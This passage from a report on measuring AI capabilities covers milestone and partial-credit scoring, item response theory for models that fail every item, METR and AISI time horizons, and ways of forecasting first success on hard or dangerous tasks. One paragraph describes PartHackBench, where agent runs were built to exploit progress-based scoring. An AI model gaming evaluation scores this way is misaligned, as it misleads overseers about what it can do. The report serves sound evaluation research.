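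The prepared starting points caused errors too. In the first task in the table, only seven of 100 runs completed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Attempts at the second milestone started from those solutions, and the estimated overall success rate was 0.1%, although 1% of full runs completed both milestones in order. When the researchers started the second milestone from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Both ways of preparing the milestone were reasonable, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40.

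The study offers little direct evidence about very rare successes, because models succeeded at least a quarter of the time on nine of the ten tasks. On the other task, the estimate was too low by a factor of 30, the largest relative error of the ten.

Expert best-of-N did worse, underestimating the actual success rate on all ten tasks, with three guided runs per task and 16 candidate actions at each step. The model completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight top-ranked choices at one bit each would imply. The team also had experts judge what share of the candidate actions would make progress, and used that share as the success rate for the step. This gave 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for the freon task, where the actual rate was 91%.

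An expert's choices can still show where an agent needs help and whether it ever produces the right action. Expert best-of-N also works on tasks that nobody can divide into milestones. Its main practical drawback is that an expert has to read a list of candidate actions at every step.

### Does partial credit reward the wrong work?

An agent can pass checkpoints by scanning a network and reading files, which a beginner could do, without getting near the step that makes an attack dangerous. Suppose the first eight steps of a ten-step task take an expert five minutes each and the last two take ten hours each. Model B, which always completes the first eight steps and never the ninth, has a checkpoint score of 80%. But those eight steps take an expert only 40 minutes, about 3% of the nearly 21 hours needed for the whole task.

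The agents in DeepRed fit this description, since many managed the early reconnaissance but then failed the later stages. Answers that scored zero on KWBench still met about half of the non-mandatory criteria, and Maloo describes them as polished work on the wrong problem. In Hao, He and colleagues' *INTERLOCK* (2026), an agent books the correct flight but does not update the schedule and budget that depend on it. Each of these partial scores reflects real work, but the work may be of little use.

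Partial credit can also reward work that the agent later undoes. Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, constructed 15 pairs of runs in which both runs ended with the same requirements met. Scoring each run by its highest progress at any point gave one run in each pair an average of 25 percentage points more than the other. Scoring only the final state removed the difference. The researchers had designed the higher-scoring runs to exploit the scoring, so the result does not show how often agents gain credit this way by accident. Scoring only the final state can also mislead in security tests, because data that an intruder has copied remain stolen even if the intruder later loses access.

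Evaluators can respond to the objection by giving difficult steps more weight, for example in proportion to the time an expert needs for them. METR (2026) reviews metrics that compare an agent's score with a person's for each amount of money, tokens or time used. With such data, an evaluator could replace a partial score of 50% with the time a person needs to reach 50%.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* rates the difficulty of each step in a cyberattack by the human skill it requires. The scale runs from 0 for newcomers to 10 for top experts, and difficulty rises roughly exponentially with each point. In a ten-step espionage operation, moving to a second computer scores 3.4 and collecting files there scores 0.8, although counting completed steps would give both the same credit. Irregular uses these ratings to describe tests, not to score agents, but evaluators could use them to weight partial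 credit.

However, human effort is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often struggle with tasks that people find easy. Weighting steps by expert time also requires expert timings for every step, and AISI has only a few for its longest cybersecurity tasks. These weights would stop model B from scoring 80% for 40 minutes of work, but they would not measure how close it is to learning the ninth step.

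Maloo responds by giving zero to any answer that misses an essential requirement. In one KWBench task, a model must write an improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who once sued a former employer for wrongful dismissal. A single vague or subjective goal could give the engineer's lawyer an argument against the company, so averaging that flaw with the plan's good features would overstate the plan's value. Every leading model scored zero on this task. Hao and colleagues apply a similar rule when they select runs for training, accepting only those that meet every required criterion.

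The rule is reasonable when one missing part makes the rest worthless, as when an attack lacks a working exploit. But it brings back the floor effect. On 110 of KWBench's 223 tasks, no tested model scored above zero, so the scores on those tasks can't show which model came closest.

Evaluators can report both kinds of score, as *OSWorld 2.0* does. Qin and colleagues also publish a "Perfect" score, which is 1 only if the judge marked no checklist item as failed, alongside their partial score. Reporting both distinguishes a model that completes no tasks and earns 5% partial credit from one that completes no tasks and earns 80%. To learn what the second model lacks, evaluators also need its success rate on each milestone. For model B, those rates would be 100% on each of the first eight steps and 0% on the ninth, so evaluators would know to test the ninth step first in its successor.

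## How is ability estimated when a model fails every item?

Milestones separate two zero-scoring models by how far each got within a task. Evaluators can also compare the models' results on other tasks. If one model solves easier problems that the other fails, it is probably closer to solving the hard one too. Item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, makes this comparison precise. It gives each item (a question or task) a difficulty and each test-taker an ability, both on the same scale.

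In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The chance of passing is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 5% when it is three units below. The scale has no natural zero point, so analysts set zero wherever is convenient.

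### The estimate after all failures

Suppose a model fails five items, each of difficulty 0. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the ability that would make the observed results most probable. A model of ability 0 would fail all five items 3% of the time. At −1 the chance is 21%, at −2 it is 53%, and at −5 it is 97%. The chance keeps rising towards 100% as ability falls but never reaches it, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity.

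An ability estimate of minus infinity means only that the test had no item easy enough to show where the model's ability lies. The data give an upper bound but no lower bound, which statisticians call a censored estimate.

The upper bound on ability follows from the upper bound on the success rate. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. On an item of difficulty 0, that rate corresponds to an ability of ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. Fifty failures on different items of that difficulty lower the bound to −2.8.

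A bound on ability, unlike a bound on a success rate, also applies to items the model has not attempted. A model of ability −0.2 would pass 10% of items of difficulty 2 and 94% of items of difficulty −3. Failing very hard items is weak evidence of low ability. Five failures at difficulty 3 give an upper bound of 2.8, and a model of that ability would pass 94% of items of difficulty 0.

The fifty failures have to come from different items. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that 83% of the model–task pairs had the same outcome on every run, compared with about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent and success rates depended only on the model and the task's length. If repeats always agreed, ten attempts at each of five items would count as only five failures, and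 the bound would stay at −0.2.

Analysts must also estimate the items' difficulties, which they do from other models' results. If every model fails an item, its estimated difficulty is plus infinity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which fits these curves to the answers of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, drops every item on which all models got the same result. Dropping these items is sensible for ranking models, but on a test of dangerous capabilities it would remove the tasks that no model can yet do.

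### What a prior contributes

A prior makes the estimate finite. Many analysts use the standard normal distribution, which puts about 95% of abilities between −2 and 2. With this prior, the most probable ability θ after n failures on items of difficulty 0 satisfies θ = −n × P, where P is the chance that a model of ability θ passes one item. For five failures, θ is about −1.2, since P is 24% at that ability and 5 × 0.24 is 1.2.

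| Failures at difficulty 0 | 95% upper bound | Most probable value, standard normal prior | Most probable value, normal prior three times as wide | Bias-corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.7 | −2.4 |
| 50 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 500 | −5.1 | −4.7 | −6.5 | −6.9 |

After five failures, the two priors imply success rates of 24% and 6% on the same items. The failures rule out high abilities, and how far the estimate falls below the bound depends on the prior. After 500 failures, the estimate from the standard normal prior is above the bound, because that prior gives almost no probability to abilities below −5.

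A flat prior is not neutral either. If every ability from −50 to 50 is equally likely beforehand, the estimate (the posterior mean) after five failures is about −26. Extending the range down to −100 lowers it to about −51, although the model's results are the same.

Exam designers can base a prior on the results of thousands of earlier students, but AI evaluators have no such stable population because each generation of models is more capable than the last. A prior based on last year's models would pull the estimate of a new model's ability down towards theirs, and underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

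### Bias correction, bounds and easier items

Bias-corrected estimates don't require choosing a prior. A common method, Firth's correction, is equivalent in this example to adding half a success and half a failure to the results. Five failures then count as half a success in six attempts, a rate of 8.3%, which corresponds to an ability of −2.4. The correction reduces the average error of maximum likelihood over many tests. But when every answer is wrong, the estimate depends only on the number and difficulty of the items, so two very different models that fail the same five items both get −2.4.

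Evaluators can instead report only the bound. This avoids claims beyond the data, but it gives a forecaster no point to plot on a trend. If the forecaster leaves such models out, the trend will begin with the first model that had some success.

Adding easier items takes more work, but it provides the missing evidence. If the model that failed five items of difficulty 0 then passes two of five items of difficulty −3, its maximum-likelihood ability becomes −3.5, with a 95% interval of roughly −5.2 to −1.8. That estimate implies about a 3% chance of passing any one of the original items.

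Easier items help because an item gives the most information about a model that passes it half the time. An item the model has a 1% chance of passing gives about one twenty-fifth as much. Test designers who don't know a model's ability in advance therefore need items of varied difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the items in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two tests of language understanding, are so similar in difficulty that each adds little information. ARC Challenge, whose questions vary more in difficulty, was much better at telling models apart.

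### Linking several tests onto one scale

The easier items can come from a different test. Suppose model M scores 30% on an easy test and zero on a hard one, while model N scores 90% and 20%. If both tests follow the Rasch curve, N's ability is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3.6 units harder. M's ability is 0.8 units below the easy test's difficulty and therefore 4.4 below the hard test's. This gives M an expected score of 1.2% on the hard test, which we could not have estimated from its zero alone.

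Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks in this way through the scores of 179 models, although only about a fifth of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. They note that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, but easier benchmarks can show that GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model of capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

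1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The slope α varies by benchmark and measures how sharply scores rise near the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models with abilities 30 and 40 points below that difficulty have expected scores of 0.2% and 0.02%. Both would probably score zero on a test of 100 puzzles, even though the 10-point difference in their abilities is half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

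Epoch AI's statistical model cannot process a score of exactly zero, so Epoch AI replaces it with 0.1%. If a model had no other scores, 0.1% on ARC-AGI would put its estimated ability about 33 points below the benchmark's difficulty. The same score on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of equal difficulty but with a slope of only 0.08, would put it about 86 points below. The estimate would then depend largely on the replacement value. Epoch AI avoids this by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so a model that has scored only zeros gets no ability estimate.

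Linking also makes the ability estimate depend on how accurately the hard benchmark's difficulty was estimated. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. If so, an evaluator who relied on those estimates would think a model that scored zero was further from success than it is.

### How time horizons are fitted

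METR's time horizons express ability in a more familiar unit. Instead of estimating a task's difficulty from models' results, METR uses the time a human expert needs to complete it. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For a task that takes a person time t, the fitted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

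Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5.

If a model fails every task, the fitted horizon shrinks towards zero, just as the ability estimate falls to minus infinity. Including very short tasks prevents this for weak models. With β at 1, a model with a two-second horizon would complete 0.06% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 20-second horizon would complete 0.6%. Few tests could distinguish those rates. On ten-second tasks, the same models would succeed 17% and 67% of the time. For this reason, METR included tasks as short as about one second, which let it estimate GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds.

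Peters (2025) applied METR's method to hacking and wrote a new set of very short command-line tasks, partly to place older models. Tasks in the full collection ranged from half a second to 25 hours of expert time. Two of the oldest models, GPT-2 XL and davinci-002, could only continue a text and were hard to run as agents, so Peters assumed that they would score zero on all three sets of hacking-competition problems. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves the short tasks as the only evidence for these models' horizons, which are then valid only if recalling a command and breaking into a server draw on the same ability.

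A small fitting choice can affect estimates most for the weakest and strongest models. Until March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on steep curves, which works like a prior that β is close to zero. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

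Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks directly from models' results and found that it hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the same relationship between human time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than METR's current ones. A forecaster who uses human time to judge how far a model is from solving a task could overestimate or underestimate the gap.

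### The same problem at the top of the scale

A model that passes every item has a maximum-likelihood ability of plus infinity, so the data give only a lower bound on its ability. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its 50% horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

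This happened even though METR (2026) had recently raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. With so little evidence from the longest tasks, results on short tasks can distort the estimate. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% at a shorter task length.

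In May 2026, AISI reached this limit with its cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed the tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had no tasks long enough to show where their reliability would drop, so the upper error bars for both models became very large. AISI could tell that both had beaten its earlier estimates of the trend, first a doubling every 8 months and later every 4.7 months, but it could not measure their horizons precisely.

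AISI kept its token cap for these tests. Without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. The cap makes the models fail some tasks, as harder tasks would, but the results then understate what the models can do.

AISI calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It draws 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve to each. Near the top of the scale, the error bars widen to reflect the uncertainty, because samples that happen to contain few failures produce very long horizons. But if a model failed every item, every sample would contain only failures and all 1,000 fits would agree. The error bars would then not reflect the uncertainty, so an evaluator has to calculate the upper bound directly.

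METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November 2026. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### When one number is not enough

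In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The same generation of models can complete software tasks that take an expert many hours, so a scale built from software tasks would not have predicted the zero on this task.

Every estimate so far assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and found that it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted values explained an average of 81% of the variation. Some exceptions followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. An evaluator who used the general scale to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do a dangerous programming task might therefore have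 underestimated the model's ability.

The same model's success rate can also vary greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A better model can also succeed on some of the tasks an earlier model scored zero on, but not others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on three of METR's public tasks. METR reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded on one of them every time, on another 83% of the time, and never on the third.

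The assumption fails most clearly when a hard task needs a skill that the easier items don't test. Suppose the easier items test attacks on office computers, and the hard task also requires an attack on industrial equipment. Two models each have an ability of 3 in office attacks, which gives them a 73% chance on that part of the hard task. Their abilities in industrial attacks are −5 and 2, and that part has a difficulty of 0. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the first model completes the whole task 0.5% of the time and the second 64%. An evaluator who had only the easier items would predict 73% for both.

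Failures on such a task are even less informative than failures on a one-skill test. The first model would keep failing however good it became at office attacks, so its failures put an upper bound only on the combination of the two skills, not on its skill at office attacks.

Analysts can estimate a separate ability for each skill, but this requires more data, and if a model fails every item, its results can't show which skill is missing. Here an evaluator would also need some easier industrial tasks to see the first model's weakness, and any later improvement, before the whole attack succeeded.

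## Can the first success be predicted from smaller or earlier models?

An ability estimate describes an existing model, but a developer about to train a larger one wants to know whether it will succeed at a task that every earlier model has failed. Researchers have tried to predict this by extrapolating the tiny success rates of small models, by fine-tuning weak models on the task, by using scores on easier tests, and by looking for early signs of the ability inside a model during training. Each method has produced some accurate forecasts, but mostly for short tasks, and nearly always after some model had scored above the floor.

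### Extrapolating tiny success rates

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that small models often improve at tasks they seem unable to do, but that their success rates are too low for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 8,000, the estimate is 0.025%. The method can in principle detect any rate above zero, but the researchers stopped after 100,000 samples per question, or 10,000 for programming problems.

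They set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computing, which makes the estimates noisy and, on average, too high. If the true success rate is 0.1%, estimates with r = 1 average about 0.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. When r is at least 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate removes this bias.

The forecast combines the power law for loss with the formula for exact matches, by which errors on single tokens compound. If the loss on each token of the correct answer falls towards zero in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of parameters and α is the same positive constant for every token, then for some constant c

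success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α × log N

Two or more small models with measurable success rates are enough to fit the line, which can then be extended to forecast a larger model's success rate. Suppose α is 0.5 and the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Each fourfold increase in model size then halves −log(success rate), so the new success rate is the square root of the old one.

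| Relative size | Success rate | Chance of scoring 0 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 64 | 24% | 7% |
| 256 | 49% | 0.1% |

The three smallest models would most likely each score zero on a ten-attempt test. PassUntil would find a success after about 100,000 attempts with the smallest model and about 300 with the next smallest, and those two rates would predict the other models' success rates.

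Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained one series on code and the other on code and ordinary text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to predict the performance of the largest. They fitted each question separately because questions improve at different speeds. On one programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% across the six models. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and 0.8% for the sixth. When a question had too few successes to fit, they estimated its success rate from the model's loss on the known answer.

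| Test | Training data | Actual success rate | Predicted, question by question | Predicted from the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 6.550% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Code and text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 5.191% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emoji) | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

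The prediction in the top row is off by only 0.05% of the true value. This is partly luck, since the same method's other three predictions were off by 2% to 19%. Even the largest error would hardly matter to a safety decision, because the right response is the same at 0.26% as at 0.31%.

A more serious limit is that the forecast covered only a short distance. The predicted model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit, and its training took about 2.5 times the compute. It still scored close to zero on Emoji Movie. With one attempt at each of the 41 questions, it would have failed them all about 90% of the time. The experiment shows that tiny success rates can be extrapolated a short way, but it did not forecast a change from zero to frequent success.

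At such low rates, lucky guesses can hide real improvement. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film titles were common words, such as "It". Small models produced these words by chance about as often as larger ones did, so including the questions would have flattened the trend.

The law also applies only to models trained in the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists HumanEval scores for models from other developers. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 28.7%, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, scored 49.4%. The 2.4-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained on code succeeded 6% of the time. It was trained on 49 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. The law correctly predicted the next model in its own series,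 but it would have been a very poor predictor of what other developers could achieve with a model of that size.

### When improvement speeds up

Hu and colleagues also studied eight tasks in which a model is given four examples of an unusual pattern and must continue it, such as rewriting a date in an odd format or reversing the letters of a word. On three of the tasks, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples for each of 20 questions, so those points were missing from the curve. The third-smallest model, about twice the size of the second-smallest, had a measurable success rate on all three.

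On the other five tasks, success rates rose faster than the law predicts, and increasingly so as models grew. A straight line through the results for the smallest models would have predicted success at too large a model size. The researchers fitted curves to these tasks only after they had all the results, and did not try to predict the results beforehand.

Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step of a task follows the law, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the law. Multiplying together the improvements on many steps therefore does not produce this acceleration. Suppose a task has two steps, and −ln(success rate) is 8 for the step that improves faster with model size and 4 for the slower one. Each tenfold increase in model size divides the first number by ten and the second by two. The totals for three successive sizes are then 12, 2.8 and 1.08, which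 give success rates of 0.0006%, 6% and 34%. Extending the line from the two smaller models would predict 52% for the third. The success rate rises rapidly while the faster step improves, but after that the slower step limits it.

A forecaster who extrapolates from small models' results on such a task will therefore expect success too early, which is a safer mistake than expecting it too late. But the proof assumes that every step follows the law. If one step depends on a skill that small models lack, the success rate for the whole task can still accelerate.

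Hu and colleagues suggest that acceleration occurs when a model has more than one way to find the answer. Suppose that at three successive sizes, −ln(success rate) is 10, 8 and 6.4 by one route and 40, 10 and 2.5 by another. The two smaller models succeed almost only by the first route, so a forecaster extrapolating from them would predict a success rate of about 0.17% for the largest model. Its actual rate is about 8%, because the second route improves faster and now produces most of the successes. A two-route curve fit the five tasks better than a straight line, but it also has more adjustable constants, and the researchers call their test of the idea superficial. If they are right, the same problem could affect forecasts for agents, which often reach a goal by a route that the evaluator did not expect.

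### Fine-tuning weaker models

PassUntil works only if small models sometimes succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast the first success when every available model does no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves the point of first success to weaker models, and more training examples move it further. An evaluator can therefore find that point for several amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolate to the few examples an untuned model sees in its prompt.

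Snell and colleagues measure a model's progress by its pre-training loss L. The score stays at a floor B until the loss has fallen to a value E, then rises in a straight line with slope A:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The value of E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit A, B, k, α and C together to the results of many fine-tuning runs, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which an untuned model should first do better than guessing. The smallest fine-tuning sets, often a few hundred examples, matter for the fit because they are closest to the untuned case.

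The researchers tested this on MMLU, the math word problems of GSM8K, the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training, none of which did appreciably better than the floor without fine-tuning. They then compared the prediction with the loss at which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters first succeeded. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a fall of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 10% higher on average.

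To find out how early the method works, Snell and colleagues withheld the more advanced copies of the small model. On MMLU, the first model to succeed used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced model needed to forecast that success. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Noise also affects these limits, since one GSM8K forecast failed even though another from less advanced models had succeeded. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used models with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but on tasks where the small models already scored above the floor.

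They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning LLaMA 2 models of three sizes, they predicted that a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Its later Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters but was trained on different data, and much more of it, so its results can't confirm or refute the forecast.

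In the APPS forecast, the predicted point was only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. A forecast that is off by 0.1 nats could therefore be wrong about which generation of models will succeed first.

The method can still work when the training data changes. OpenLLaMA, the family of models used in these tests, has a second version trained on different data. Using the 3-billion-parameter models, the researchers correctly predicted that the second version would pass the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first, with loss measured on the same text for both. This required fine-tuning small models from each version.

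### Using scores on easier tests

Fine-tuning many models is expensive, and developers rarely publish the copies they save during training. Ruan and colleagues instead used public scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in these scores. One reflects general ability, another mostly reasoning and the third mostly programming.

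They then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a harder task from a weighted sum of these three numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that these "observational scaling laws" have the same form as earlier laws that predicted scores from model scale, but use estimated abilities instead of scale. A forecaster can therefore fit one curve to models from different developers, even if one gets much more ability than another from the same compute.

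Wei and colleagues had called four of the tasks emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the weaker models and used it to predict the stronger models' scores. They could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply using models that were only slightly better than guessing, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. On another task, transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the forecast did not match the actual rise, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests that skill.

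The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves predicted the four emergent tasks accurately. They were somewhat off for mathematics problems that models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, but were still more accurate than predictions based on compute.

The same approach worked for simple agents. On AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, the researchers left out the top models and predicted their scores from those of weaker ones. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, although both scored more than 10 percentage points above any model used for the fit. Programming ability had a large weight in both predictions.

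However, some of the weaker models must already score above the floor on the hard task. If they all score zero, the data are consistent with a curve that begins to rise just beyond the best of them or very far beyond it. Because of this limit, Ruan and colleagues had to include stronger models in the fit when they tried harder benchmarks, and they left out benchmarks on which no existing open model did better than trivially.

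### How forecasts for agents turned out

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well the best agents would do about a year later. They first tried six methods on 38 older models. One of the most accurate predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The Elo rating reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other models. They chose this method because the data it needs are public even for the leading models.

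They made a low forecast for agents with a simple scaffold and a high one based on the best published results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on the scaffold, at about 33% with their simple one and 62% with the best public one.

For January 2026, the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 80.9% in November 2025, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. That is fairly close to the higher forecast, which is the fairer comparison for a record.

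The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, were much too low, at 55% and 66%. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of its attempts. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026), succeeded in every attempt. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 problems, so the model's score on the full set could be as low as 87.5%, which is still far above 66%.

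Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error. They fitted their curves mostly to models that predate training to reason at length, so they said progress might be faster than predicted. They also noted that few people had yet tried to get good results on Cybench, so even the high forecast was based on weak scaffolds. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, their interval for when models would match human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much with planning.

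None of these forecasts started from a score of zero, since agents could already solve some tasks on each benchmark. Forecasts for harder tests may also have large errors, as the Cybench forecast did, because forecasters would have even less to extrapolate from.

### Warning signs inside a training run

Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed affects when a small model learns to repeat an earlier sequence, so a forecast for a given model size can still be wrong about a particular model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the timing for each training run from a change inside the model.

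To continue a repeated sequence, a model usually first develops an attention component that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, and raised an alarm when this component became strong enough. The models learned to repeat sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, and the alarm typically came 975 steps earlier. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order of their alarms. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

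Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model whose training text contained less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of the 15 such models in the main experiment set off the alarm. But in another artificial language, where looking at the previous token was useful for a different reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. Requiring some early improvement in behaviour as well as the internal sign removed these false alarms.

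The fixed interval failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The time between the alarm and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the training step at which the alarm came. Howe derived this ratio from earlier runs and confirmed it on five new ones. If it also held for a large model that gained an ability on day 60 of training, the alarm would come on about day 50.

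Nobody has shown that changes inside a model can predict its first success on a hard task. Howe studied one simple ability in models with one or two layers, and already knew which internal change to look for. In saved copies of larger public models from three families, the internal change also comes before the ability, but these copies can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs. Researchers know of no comparable sign that a model is about to become able to attack a computer network.

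### Long and dangerous tasks

Sampling becomes expensive when each attempt is long. In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, 98 runs on security tasks such as finding a backdoor hidden in a compiled program took an average of 45 minutes each and cost $420 in total, about $4.29 per run. At that price, 100,000 attempts at one task would cost about $429,000. Estimating a success rate of 0.1% from two successes would take about 2,000 attempts and cost about $8,600, which a large developer could afford for a few important tasks. But PassUntil requires such an estimate for several models, and the smaller ones will usually need more attempts.

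Fine-tuning has a different obstacle, a possible shortage of examples. Snell and colleagues needed at least a few hundred for each task, and there may be few complete records of a long attack on a network. Creating more would produce a dangerous training set. Evaluators could use harmless tasks that need similar skills, but then the forecast would depend on how closely those tasks match the dangerous one. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning works as well for agents, which must combine many skills.

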